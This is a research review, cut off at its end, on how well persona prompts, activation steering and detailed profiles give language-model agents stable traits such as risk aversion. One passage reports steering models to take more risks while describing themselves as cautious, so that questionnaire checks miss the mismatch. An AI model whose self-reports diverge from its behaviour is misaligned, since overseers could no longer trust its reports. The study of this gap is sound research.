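A simulation with many agents can use one model and give each agent its own multiplier, whereas fine-tuning needs a separate set of adjustments for each level of the trait. However, the researcher needs access to the model's activations, which the companies behind most leading models do not provide. The researcher also cannot read the right multiplier directly from a person's survey score or from r. To build an agent with r = 0.5, the researcher has to try different multipliers until the agent chooses a certain $30 over the $100 gamble but chooses the gamble over a certain $20.

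## Does an agent given a risk trait act on it?

An agent that follows a formula always acts on its risk aversion, but a language-model agent may not. In some experiments, a short description of an attitude to risk changed a model's choices far more than real differences in risk tolerance change people's choices. In others, a description changed the model's questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on its choices. The effect depends largely on how closely the description resembles an instruction for the task, and on whether it is in the prompt or built into a steering direction.

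### A race between two companies

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a game that people had already played in an experiment by Domingos and Han. Two players each run a company in a race to develop AI. In every round, a player chooses Safe, which moves the company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 steps and pays 1.4 points more. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends at random, after nine rounds on average. The company in front wins 100 points, or each gets 50 if they are level. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability of

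maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race. At 60%, a winner who played Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20% chance of losing everything.

Before the race, the human players chose between gambles for real money, and their choices gave each of them a score from 0 (most risk averse) to 5 (least risk averse). This score had almost no relation to how often they played Unsafe (r = −0.015, n = 341). The average rate of Unsafe play was between 49% and 62% at every score.

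For the language models, Pham and colleagues adapted the same scale of gambles into six personas and put one in the prompt. The table shows how much Unsafe play rose from the most cautious persona to the boldest.

| Model | Rise in Unsafe play (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
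| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

The most and least cautious people differed by only about five points, which could easily be chance. The personas had an effect 10 to 20 times as large.

The six levels did not always work as a gradual scale either. The next table shows how often the leading player chose Unsafe in races with three to five players.

| Persona | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
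|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 84% |
| Levels 1–2 (cautious) | 6% | 3% |
| Levels 3–4 | 41% | 96% |
| Levels 5–6 (bold) | 63% | 99% |

The persona almost completely determined how GPT-5.4-nano played. If a researcher gave its agents a realistic spread of risk scores, one group would nearly always play Safe and the other would nearly always play Unsafe.

Pham and colleagues conclude that a risk persona is a strong instruction about which policy to follow, not evidence that the model has a stable risk preference. A human's risk score describes the person before the game but doesn't determine how they will play. The persona, however, is part of the information the model uses to choose, and the model can easily interpret "risk-averse" as an instruction to play Safe.

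A model may also follow the label because it cannot work out the trade-off. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules of the race correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report this test for the models in the persona experiment, which are mostly much newer, so this explanation is only a possibility.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because nobody told the human players to act boldly or cautiously. People asked to play a daring character might also choose Unsafe in nearly every round. But a simulation that uses a persona to represent a measured trait treats playing a character as equivalent to having the trait, and the results show that the two differ.

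Safe is also not always the cautious choice in this game. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60%, and the rival plays Unsafe once. A player who always chooses Safe loses the race and ends with 8.6 points, while a player who also plays Unsafe once ties and gets 60 points, with a 6.7% chance of losing them. Many cautious people would prefer the second outcome. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of people's next move. People's risk scores differed between groups with different patterns of play, so the trait may affect how people respond to the race even though it does not predict how often they play Unsafe.

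### Risk personas where risk should not matter

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested risk personas in an auction where a bidder's attitude to risk should make no difference. Three bidders each know what the item is worth to them, between $0 and $49, and submit one secret bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose the item is worth $30 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $25, any bid above $25 wins and costs $25, while a bid of $24 loses the auction and gives up a $5 profit. If the highest rival bid is $33, a bid of $34 would win, but the bidder would pay $33 for something worth $30. No other bid does better than $30, whatever the rivals do, so cautious and bold bidders should both bid $30.

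The personas described risk attitudes by how much a bidder would pay for a coin toss that pays $0 or $10. A risk-averse bidder would pay only $4, a risk-neutral bidder $5 and a risk-seeking bidder $6. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B.

| Persona | Average bid compared with the item's value |
|---|---|
| None | $2.67 too low |
| Risk averse | $4.71 too low |
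| Risk neutral | $1.82 too low |

The risk-averse persona increased the average size of the error in all four models. With the risk-seeking persona, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 too much on average, while the other models changed less. The average size of the error across all four rose only from $3.20 to $3.49, which implies that the other three bid closer to the item's value than before. They usually bid too low, and the risk-seeking persona partly corrected this.

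The same personas affected a school-choice task in which four simulated students each ranked four schools. Ranking the schools honestly was the best strategy because a rejection by one school did not hurt a student's chances at the next, so there was no reason to play safe by moving a less popular school up the list. Without a persona, the models put 4.2% of the pairs of schools in the wrong order. With the risk-averse persona, this rose to about 18.8%. The other two personas also made the rankings worse, but by less.

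These errors could mislead a researcher who simulates a market. Filling an auction with risk-averse agents would lower prices, and the researcher might conclude that risk aversion lowers prices under these rules. The actual cause would be that the persona makes the models play badly. The persona also makes the agents less like people, who tend to bid too high in laboratory versions of this auction.

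All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. Zhu, Shah and Parkes also ran the auction with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average error without a persona was only three cents. They report no risk-persona results for these newer models, so it is unclear whether a model that can work out the best bid would still abandon that bid when told it is risk averse.

### Describing risk without taking it

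Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in their steering experiments, reported in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They added directions for risk-taking to the activations of four open models, the 7B versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3 and the 8B versions of Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3. They then checked whether each direction changed the model's behaviour, its self-reports (answers to questionnaires about itself), or both.

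Two tasks measured behaviour. In the Columbia Card Task, the model saw how many of 32 face-down cards carried a loss and how large the gains and losses were, then stated how many cards it would turn over. In the balloon task, it stated in advance how many times it would pump the balloon. One of the two questionnaires covered the Big Five personality traits, and the other asked how likely the model would be to do 30 risky things.

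The directions came from four kinds of material:

- Task instructions told the model to take or avoid risks in the task itself, for example "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible".
- The model's own choices involved no description at all. The researchers compared the model's activations on boards where it wanted to turn over many cards with those on boards where it wanted to turn over few.
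- Risk descriptions portrayed a bold or cautious person, such as someone who goes skydiving without hesitation.
- Big Five profiles described the personality that tends to go with risk-taking, without mentioning risk.

Adding any direction to a model's activations can disturb its answers, so Kocielnik, Song and colleagues also tried eight random directions in each model. They counted an effect only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions. The table gives the median effects, measured in these standard deviations.

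| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (Big Five) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering models with risk descriptions and Big Five profiles passed 31 of 40 self-report tests but none of 40 behaviour tests. The models described themselves as risk-takers but did not take more risks. Steering with directions derived from the model's own choices passed all 16 behaviour tests but had little effect on self-reports.

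Even when the steering was made up to eight times stronger, the average effect of the descriptions on behaviour stayed within the range produced by random directions. Some individual effects became detectable, but some of these were the opposite of what was intended. For example, steering Qwen with descriptions of risk-takers made it turn over fewer cards.

The directions from the model's own choices look more promising, but they do not represent a general risk tolerance either. A direction from one task kept only 7% of its effect on the other. One reason may be that boards in the card task differ in how many cards carry a loss, and a model turns over more cards when few do. The direction may therefore partly represent how favourable a board looks rather than the model's willingness to take risks, and so would not help on the balloon task.

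The two kinds of direction were also largely independent, so the researchers could combine them to make a model take more risks while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse. This worked in 69–89% of attempts, depending on the model. A modeller who checks an agent only with a questionnaire could therefore approve one that behaves contrary to its answers.

### Do a model's answers predict its choices?

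Some questionnaires do predict how a model will behave without steering. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on the card task and on tests of honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy (agreeing with others against one's own judgement). Before each task, they asked the model either general Big Five questions or specific ones, such as whether it intended to follow a cautious strategy in the card task. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and wording, and correlated its answers with its behaviour across these runs.

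| Task | Specific questions | Big Five, best trait |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Card task (risk-taking) | 0.22 | 0.06–0.07 |

Answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on these three tasks, similar to the correlations between people's intentions and their behaviour. Risk-taking was the least predictable of the three. Of 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behaviour, only three were statistically significant, and two of those had the wrong sign.

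In these results, the model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, so it could see its answers when it made its choices. The questionnaire may therefore have influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues found that a model asked to assess a strategy tends to adopt it. When they moved the task to a new conversation, most of the agreement between answers and behaviour disappeared. It remained mainly for implicit bias and honesty, where behaviour depended less on what the model had just read.

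Persona prompts made the models' questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations but did not bring their behaviour into line with those answers. Cho and colleagues obtained clearly different questionnaire scores from one-word risk labels. Their result is therefore evidence that a model can describe the investor it is playing, but weak evidence about how that investor would trade.

### Why the experiments disagree

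Risk personas changed behaviour by up to 98 points in the race, but steering with risk descriptions had no detectable effect. The experiments differ in wording, models and how the researchers introduced the trait.

The strongest evidence is for an effect of wording. An instruction to turn over as many cards as possible is also an instruction to answer with a large number, which would raise the model's score even if it had no concept of risk. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues removed the parts of their steering directions that represented such cues, including references to larger quantities. The directions derived from task instructions then kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for those derived from the model's own choices.

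Similar cues may have inflated the personas' effects. The race offers options named Safe and Unsafe, which match a cautious and a bold persona almost word for word. The risk-averse bidder in the auction offers $4 for a gamble worth $5 on average, and a model could copy this by bidding below the item's value. Copying a low bid cannot explain the school rankings, which involve no prices, so the models must also have applied a broader idea of caution. Repeating the race with neutral option names would show how much of the effect depends on the wording.

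Putting a description in the prompt also affects models differently from steering. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues prompted the same four models with the texts used to build their steering directions. For each text, they calculated the change in behaviour as a share of the combined change in behaviour and self-report. A share of 0.5 means that both changed equally, and a share near 0 means that almost all the change was in self-report.

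| Text | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Command to turn over as many cards as possible | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Stated intention to follow a bold strategy in the card task | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Description of a thrill-seeker | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Description of a risk-taker in six areas of life | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Big Five profile | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Behaviour's share of the effect was higher with a prompt than with steering in 21 of 28 comparisons. The prompt's absolute effect on behaviour was also much larger. Steering with the description of a thrill-seeker had about 1% of the prompt's effect on behaviour at the initial strength, and 7% at eight times that strength. The failure in all 40 behaviour tests therefore applies to steering, and does not show that trait descriptions in prompts do nothing. But even in a prompt, descriptions of a person mainly changed the questionnaire answers, while a stated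 intention about the task changed behaviour at least as much as it changed the answers.

Stated intentions also affected behaviour in another task. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), each persona stated an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. Llama-3.3-70B's fitted risk preference was 0.33 with the cautious persona and 1.40 with the bold one.

Model size explains less. The steering experiments used only models with seven or eight billion weights, so they cannot show whether larger models would link self-description and behaviour more closely. But persona prompts changed the behaviour of these same models, so a model does not have to be large for a persona to affect what it does. In the race, one of OpenAI's smallest models had the weakest response and another had one of the strongest. None of these experiments varied size alone, so they cannot rule out that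 it has a smaller effect.

A trait's effect can reverse from one model to another. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) used prompts to give GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo different levels of each Big Five trait. For each gamble, the model gave the certain amount it would accept instead, and the researchers used these answers to estimate the parameters of prospect theory. Higher openness went with a higher α in GPT-4o (r = 0.63) but a lower α in GPT-4-Turbo. A higher α means less risk aversion for gains. Research on people has found a link in the same direction as in GPT-4o.

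Even GPT-4o, which was close to risk neutral without a persona, did not become truly risk seeking for gains at any level of any Big Five trait. A modeller could not use these traits to create agents that prefer a gamble to its average payoff, at least with that model. The experiment also asked for stated values rather than choices, and people's valuations and choices often disagree.

### Testing an agent's behaviour

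The newest models in these experiments, the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models in the race, responded strongly to risk personas. For prompted agents built on current models, the greater danger is therefore that the trait has too much influence. The correlation between people's measured risk tolerance and their everyday behaviour is usually below 0.2, so an agent whose choices almost always follow its risk label exaggerates the differences between people.

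A modeller can check for this by running the same agent on the simulated task at several trait levels, then comparing the differences in its choices with the differences between the choices of real people who have different trait scores. The check should use the task itself because questionnaire answers can change without any change in behaviour. It should also include a case where the trait ought to make no difference, such as the auction, to see whether the assigned trait changes the agent's choices anyway.

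If the trait has too much influence, a milder label may not help. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe play jumped from 3% to 96% between neighbouring pairs of levels. A researcher could mix the two extremes instead. If bold agents received the bold persona in 60% of decisions and cautious agents in 55%, with the cautious persona in the rest, they would play Unsafe about 61% and 56% of the time. That is close to the five-point difference among people. But the persona percentages would come entirely from human data, so the model would not help predict how much the trait matters. In the race, where people's scores did not predict how often they played Unsafe, it is simpler to leave the trait out.

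## Does the trait stay the same across tasks and long interactions?

A trait stored as a number stays the same until the program changes it, but the effect of a trait described in text can weaken. In conversations of 18 to 28 turns, simulated people behaved less and less like their personas. In the study that also asked them about themselves, their answers hardly changed. Repeating the persona slows this change in behaviour but does not stop it. Some models have a fairly steady attitude to risk across tasks, but one persona can produce quite different priorities in different games.

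### Why a persona in text can fade

An agent in Epstein's model of rebellion keeps the same risk aversion throughout, but a language-model agent generates its persona's behaviour anew in every reply, from the persona prompt and the whole conversation so far. The prompt doesn't change, but it becomes a smaller part of the model's input. If the persona is 200 words long and each turn adds 100 words, the persona makes up two thirds of the text after one turn and a tenth after 18 turns.

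Persona drift is the gradual loss of an assigned profile during a long interaction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that models attend less to the persona as the conversation grows. Training may add to the problem. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that training chat models to be helpful makes them too cheerful to play someone who is depressed or disagreeable.

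The conversation topic also affects how stable a persona is, at least for a model's default persona as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that over conversations of up to 15 turns, this persona drifted little in coding and writing but much more in therapy and philosophy. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that replacing the earlier history with a shorter version did not reliably undo the drift in very long coding sessions.

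### Steady answers, fading behaviour

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD and measured drift in two ways. The agents rated themselves on a psychological questionnaire for ADHD, and three language models that had not seen the persona rated the agents on the matching observer version. Both versions were scored from 0 to 36.

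In the first experiment, each agent described a typical workday once. The persona accounted for about 90% of the differences in both scores across 3,473 runs, so repeated runs with the same persona gave nearly the same result. In the second experiment, agents held 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each with a partner who asked simple, neutral questions.

| Persona | Own answers, turn 6 | Own answers, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
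|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The agents' own answers did not change, but the observers saw fewer and fewer symptoms in the high and moderate personas. The agents fill in the questionnaire with their persona description still in the prompt, so their steady answers may reflect little more than that description.

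The three groups' average scores stayed in the right order, but individual agents became harder to tell apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a high-ADHD agent would show more symptoms than a moderate one in about 82% of random pairs at turn 6 and 71% at turn 18.

Some of the decline may also have occurred because later topics offered fewer chances to show symptoms. The observers rated all the text so far, and they may judge it differently as it gets longer. They also agreed with each other less by turn 18. The decline varied by model. For the high persona, it was 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

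### Slowing the drift

Leins and colleagues compared several remedies in 1,200 conversations, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each agent played a student with moderate or high ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them from the agent. After every four turns, four models rated only those four turns on a scale from 0 to 54, so the growing length of the conversation could not directly affect the ratings.

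There were three kinds of remedy:

- A reminder told the agent to remember its persona, without repeating it.
- Repetition gave the agent the full persona again.
- Specific instructions came from a separate model, which compared the agent's latest ratings with its first ones and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. If the agent had become too calm, for example, it might be told to show more restlessness.

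The researchers gave reminders and repetitions either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. They gave specific instructions only when they detected drift. The last column shows how much more slowly the score fell with each remedy than without one, measured from when the remedies could first take effect.

| Remedy | First score | Last score | Slower decline |
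|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, when drifting | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when drifting | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instructions, when drifting | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Intervening only after an agent drifted gave no clear advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule. It also took more interventions, typically four or five instead of three, because the agents drifted so often.

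Even with specific instructions, the average score fell by 7.7 points. The fitted rate of decline implies that about six of those points disappeared between the first two ratings, before any instruction could take effect. Giving the instructions earlier might therefore help, though Leins and colleagues did not test this.

The 87% figure probably overstates how well specific instructions preserve a persona. The instructions came from the same questionnaire items the judges used to score the agent, so the agent may have learned what to display for the test. The method would also be risky in a study of investment, because if a monitor tells a simulated investor to buy more shares whenever it becomes cautious, the researcher is deciding the behaviour the simulation is supposed to predict.

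### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues had language models play a patient, a student or a chat partner in conversations of 10 to 60 turns, and used another model to judge whether each line fitted the persona. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding lines that fitted so that it would produce more of them.

This training raised consistency with the persona by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student, and consistency stayed high in longer conversations. Before the training, the chat partner's lines almost never contradicted each other (a score of 0.99 out of 1) but often did not fit the persona (0.62), so an agent can be consistent with itself without matching the persona the researcher described.

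Abdulhai and colleagues trained simulated patients with depression, partly to stop them from being "cured" after a few turns. But they acknowledge that their training reward may also penalise justified changes. A simulated patient trained this way might show no improvement even after a conversation that would help a real person.

### Reacting to daily events

In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) tested whether simulated people change when they should. They created 300 employees with fixed personalities and a story for each of six workdays. The 34 models they analysed all read the same stories and, after each day, rated the employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and sense that it was safe to speak up. Vaid and Whillans then compared the results with published research on people.

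Most models got the balance between lasting differences and daily changes about right. Links between personality and average ratings were in the right direction in 84.3% of cases. The set-up may have helped, because Vaid and Whillans had calculated each simulated employee's usual levels from its personality.

The models did much worse at linking daily changes to their causes. A day's conditions moved a simulated employee's ratings in the right direction in about 73% of cases, but the correlations were only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in people. Larger models did no better.

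A model gave almost the same ratings when it read the same story again, so random answers do not explain the weak link. The ratings may instead have depended on other details in the stories, which a separate model had written. A simulated person's mood can therefore vary by a realistic amount from day to day and still hardly depend on the events the researcher wants to study.

### One attitude to risk across tasks?

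An agent could keep its persona through a long conversation and still behave differently when the task changes. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models without personas, along with 100 people. The tasks were to steer a drone through wind and obstacles, decide how urgently a patient needs care, and divide money between investments. In each task, the agent rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision that was scored from cautious to bold. By comparing decisions made at the same danger rating, they could distinguish a bold agent from one that had failed to notice the danger.

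Five of the six models ranked in the same order of risk-taking in all three tasks. Grok 4 took the most risk in the drone task and the least in the other two. Including it lowers the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others to 0.33. Six models are too few to show that language models in general have a stable attitude to risk, especially when the perfect agreement depends on leaving out the one model that did not fit.

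The models also covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people. Some of this is due to sample size, since six random draws from a bell curve span, on average, only about half the range of 100 draws. But *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* found a similar result with 100 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B. Without personas, they had about half the human spread in fitted risk preference. These agents all used the same model and instructions, so their differences came from chance or from what happened during the task, not from assigned traits.

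A model's attitude to risk can also change with the size of the stakes. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a certain amount and a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its average. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of the average for certainty when the average was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0% to about 8%. To reproduce Claude Sonnet 5's choices, r, the single number for risk aversion in the utility function, would have to rise from about 0.75 to 1.9. People have also become more cautious at higher stakes in experiments with real money, so a changing attitude may be more realistic here than a fixed r.

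Rewording the question barely changed the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more consistent because they calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. If so, this consistency is weak evidence that the same models would keep an assigned risk tolerance.

### One persona in several games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models personas with different priorities, such as their own earnings, another player's earnings or the environment. They used the agents' choices in three games to estimate how much weight each agent gave to each outcome, allowing for mistakes and short-sighted planning.

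The estimated weights broadly followed the personas, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. Some personas nevertheless changed a lot between games. Agents told to care only about the environment should have given it a weight of 1:

| Game | Weight on the environment |
|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 0.88 |
| Contributing to prevent a shared loss | 0.99 |
| Using a shared resource that can run out | 0.42 |

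A researcher who checked this persona only in the second game would think it worked almost perfectly. Without personas, the models also behaved more selfishly in the games than in simple choice tests, where they valued the other player's earnings about as much as their own. In the games, they gave those earnings almost no weight.

Agents can also be inconsistent between surveys and conversation. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, used short surveys to profile agents running on nine open models, then checked whether the agents' conversations were consistent with those profiles. The agents reproduced broad trends but failed more detailed tests.

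### Drifting and staying rigid

An agent can fail by changing when the person would not, or by staying the same when the person would change.

| | Agent stays the same | Agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Person would stay the same** | Correct if the profile was right | Drift |
| **Person would change** | Rigidity | Correct if the change has the right direction and size |

The change in the ADHD personas counts as drift because nothing in a friendly chat about school would reduce a real student's symptoms. A simulated patient who never responds to treatment would be too rigid. The simulated employees fall into the bottom right cell, but their reactions to the day's conditions were far too weak. A score that only measures consistency cannot detect rigidity, because it is high whenever an agent stays the same, even if the real person would have changed.

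An agent can also be consistently wrong. Suppose every simulated investor puts twice as much into shares as the person it represents, every week for a year. The test–retest correlation would be 1, even though every predicted amount would be twice the real one.

The remedies for drift can preserve such errors. Leins and colleagues' specific instructions steer an agent back towards its own first ratings, and Abdulhai and colleagues' training rewards an agent for matching its persona, even if that persona is a stereotype. Retesting the agent would not reveal the mistake, because that requires comparing its behaviour with the real person's.

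## How well do detailed fixed profiles predict a particular person's answers?

A detailed profile can help a language model predict a particular person's answers, but how much depends on the question. When the profile covers related questions, the best agents match people's survey answers almost as often as people give the same answers when asked again. In new studies on varied topics, agents barely distinguish one person from another, and predicting the average answer for everyone is slightly more accurate.

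### Agents built from interviews

The most favourable results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions, and a Big Five questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

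The researchers put each person's interview, survey answers or both into a prompt and asked a language model to answer as that person. The 2026 version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table compares agents given only demographic facts with agents given both the interview and the survey. The last column divides the full-profile agents' score by the participants' own retest score.

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Same people after two weeks | Ratio |
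|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey, identical answers | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 0.92 |
| Big Five, correlation | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Economic games, average error (0–1) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.38 |

For the games, a ratio above 1 means the agents' errors were larger than the differences between people's choices on the two occasions.

The ratio of 0.92 for the social survey should be compared with what is possible without any information about individuals. Choosing the most common answer to every question matches 59.3% of people's answers, a ratio of 0.75. The full profiles closed about two thirds of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency, while demographic facts closed almost none of it.

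The correlation for the Big Five is even easier to misread, because Park and colleagues calculate it across each person's five traits rather than across people. If most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, an agent that gives everyone this typical pattern gets a high correlation. The demographic agents reached a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 points on a 5-point scale, the same error as predicting the average score for everyone would give. The full profiles reduced the error to 0.47, about halfway to people's own retest error of 0.30.

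Park and colleagues tried not to give the agents the answers. They removed from each profile the survey questions being asked and, for the Big Five, every question about the trait being predicted. They also dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. Even so, the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answer to roughly another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are legitimate predictions, but they rely on facts about a person's life, so they are weak evidence that the agent has captured a lasting trait.

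The agents did worst in games where participants decided how much money to share, whether to trust another player and whether to cooperate. Agents with the richest profiles had an average error of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues attribute this to agents choosing the most profitable option more often than people do. The lowest error, 0.24, came from a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B that they had fine-tuned on other participants' choices, and that model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

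None of the games measures risk tolerance directly, but their results show that a person's two-hour description of their life and values may be of little help in predicting what they do with money.

### New studies with the same people

In a harder test of digital twins, Peng and colleagues invited people from the Twin-2K-500 survey to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to algorithms in hiring. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. Their profiles had ample information about traits, including answers to 279 questions on personality and 34 on economic preferences such as risk aversion.

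The table shows how the results changed with the amount of information. Accuracy reflects the average miss, as before, and the correlation is calculated across people for each outcome.

| Profile | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty prompt | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |

With a correlation of 0.197, a twin would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, assuming that answers follow bell curves. Demographics alone would give about 55%.

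The full profile was not significantly more accurate than demographics alone (P = 0.37). This result appears in both an early version of the study, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), and the article published in *Science Advances* in September 2026. The article also reports that the full profile was significantly more accurate than the empty prompt, but by only 0.014.

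Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the survey, but none did much better. The highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and with its randomness setting at zero. A short summary again worked about as well as the full profile, so the profile's length was not the main obstacle.

Twins matched people's answers more closely on questions about personality and social life than on questions about politics. They also did worse when one answer was more socially acceptable, apparently because they tended to choose it.

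Peng and colleagues think the twins rely too heavily on demographic stereotypes. On average, a twin's answer differed by 13% of the scale from that of a twin given only the person's demographics, and by 25% from the real person's answer. This is suggestive, but the comparison is biased towards the demographics-only twin, because both twins run on the same model and a person's answer also contains random error that no twin could match.

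Even a correlation of 0.2 can be useful if collecting data is expensive. The 2025 version estimates that a conventional machine-learning model would need answers from about 180 people in each new study to match the correlation the twins achieve without any.

### Demographic profiles against a lookup table

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, show that a demographic prompt adds little to ordinary survey data. They compared four language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries.

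| | Lookup table | Models, one answer per person |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 58.9% | 49.6–58.7% |
| World Values Survey | 38.8% | 17.0–24.9% |

Asking for a probability for each answer instead of a single answer helped somewhat, but no model beat the table. A logistic regression (a standard statistical method) using the same demographic facts did better than the table on the American survey, with 62.2%. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the conclusion.

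Chen and colleagues did not test detailed profiles, but their results are relevant because digital twins are often compared with demographics-only agents. A twin that outperforms such an agent may still be no better than a table of other people's answers.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how twins can be accurate while capturing little that is specific to the individual. They divide each answer into parts. In an invented example, three people rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to invest in shares and to ride a motorcycle, answering many times so that random error averages out. The brackets show how far each person's rating is from the average for that question.

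| | Shares | Motorcycle | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 8 (+3) | 2 (−1) | +1 |
| Goran | 2 (−3) | 6 (+3) | 0 |
| Hana | 5 (0) | 1 (−2) | −1 |
| **Item mean** | **5** | **3** | |

The item mean is the average human answer to one question. It is the same for everyone, so it contains no information about the individual. The deviation is the difference between a person's answer and the item mean.

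A deviation has a stable part and noise. If Farah gives shares a 9 one day, her deviation is +4, of which +3 is stable and +1 is noise. Repeated answers show how large each part is across a group, as with test–retest correlations.

The stable part also has two components. Farah's answers are 1 point above average overall, which is her general tendency. Her answer about shares is another 2 points higher, which is specific to that question. Her 9 is therefore

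5 (item mean) + 1 (general tendency) + 2 (specific to shares) + 1 (noise)

A profile containing only a person's general tendency would predict 6 for Farah on shares and 4 on the motorcycle, when her usual answers are 8 and 2. It would predict the item mean for Goran on both questions and miss by 3 points each time. The average miss across all six answers is 2 points, the same as when predicting the item mean for everyone.

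### Why the average answer is more accurate

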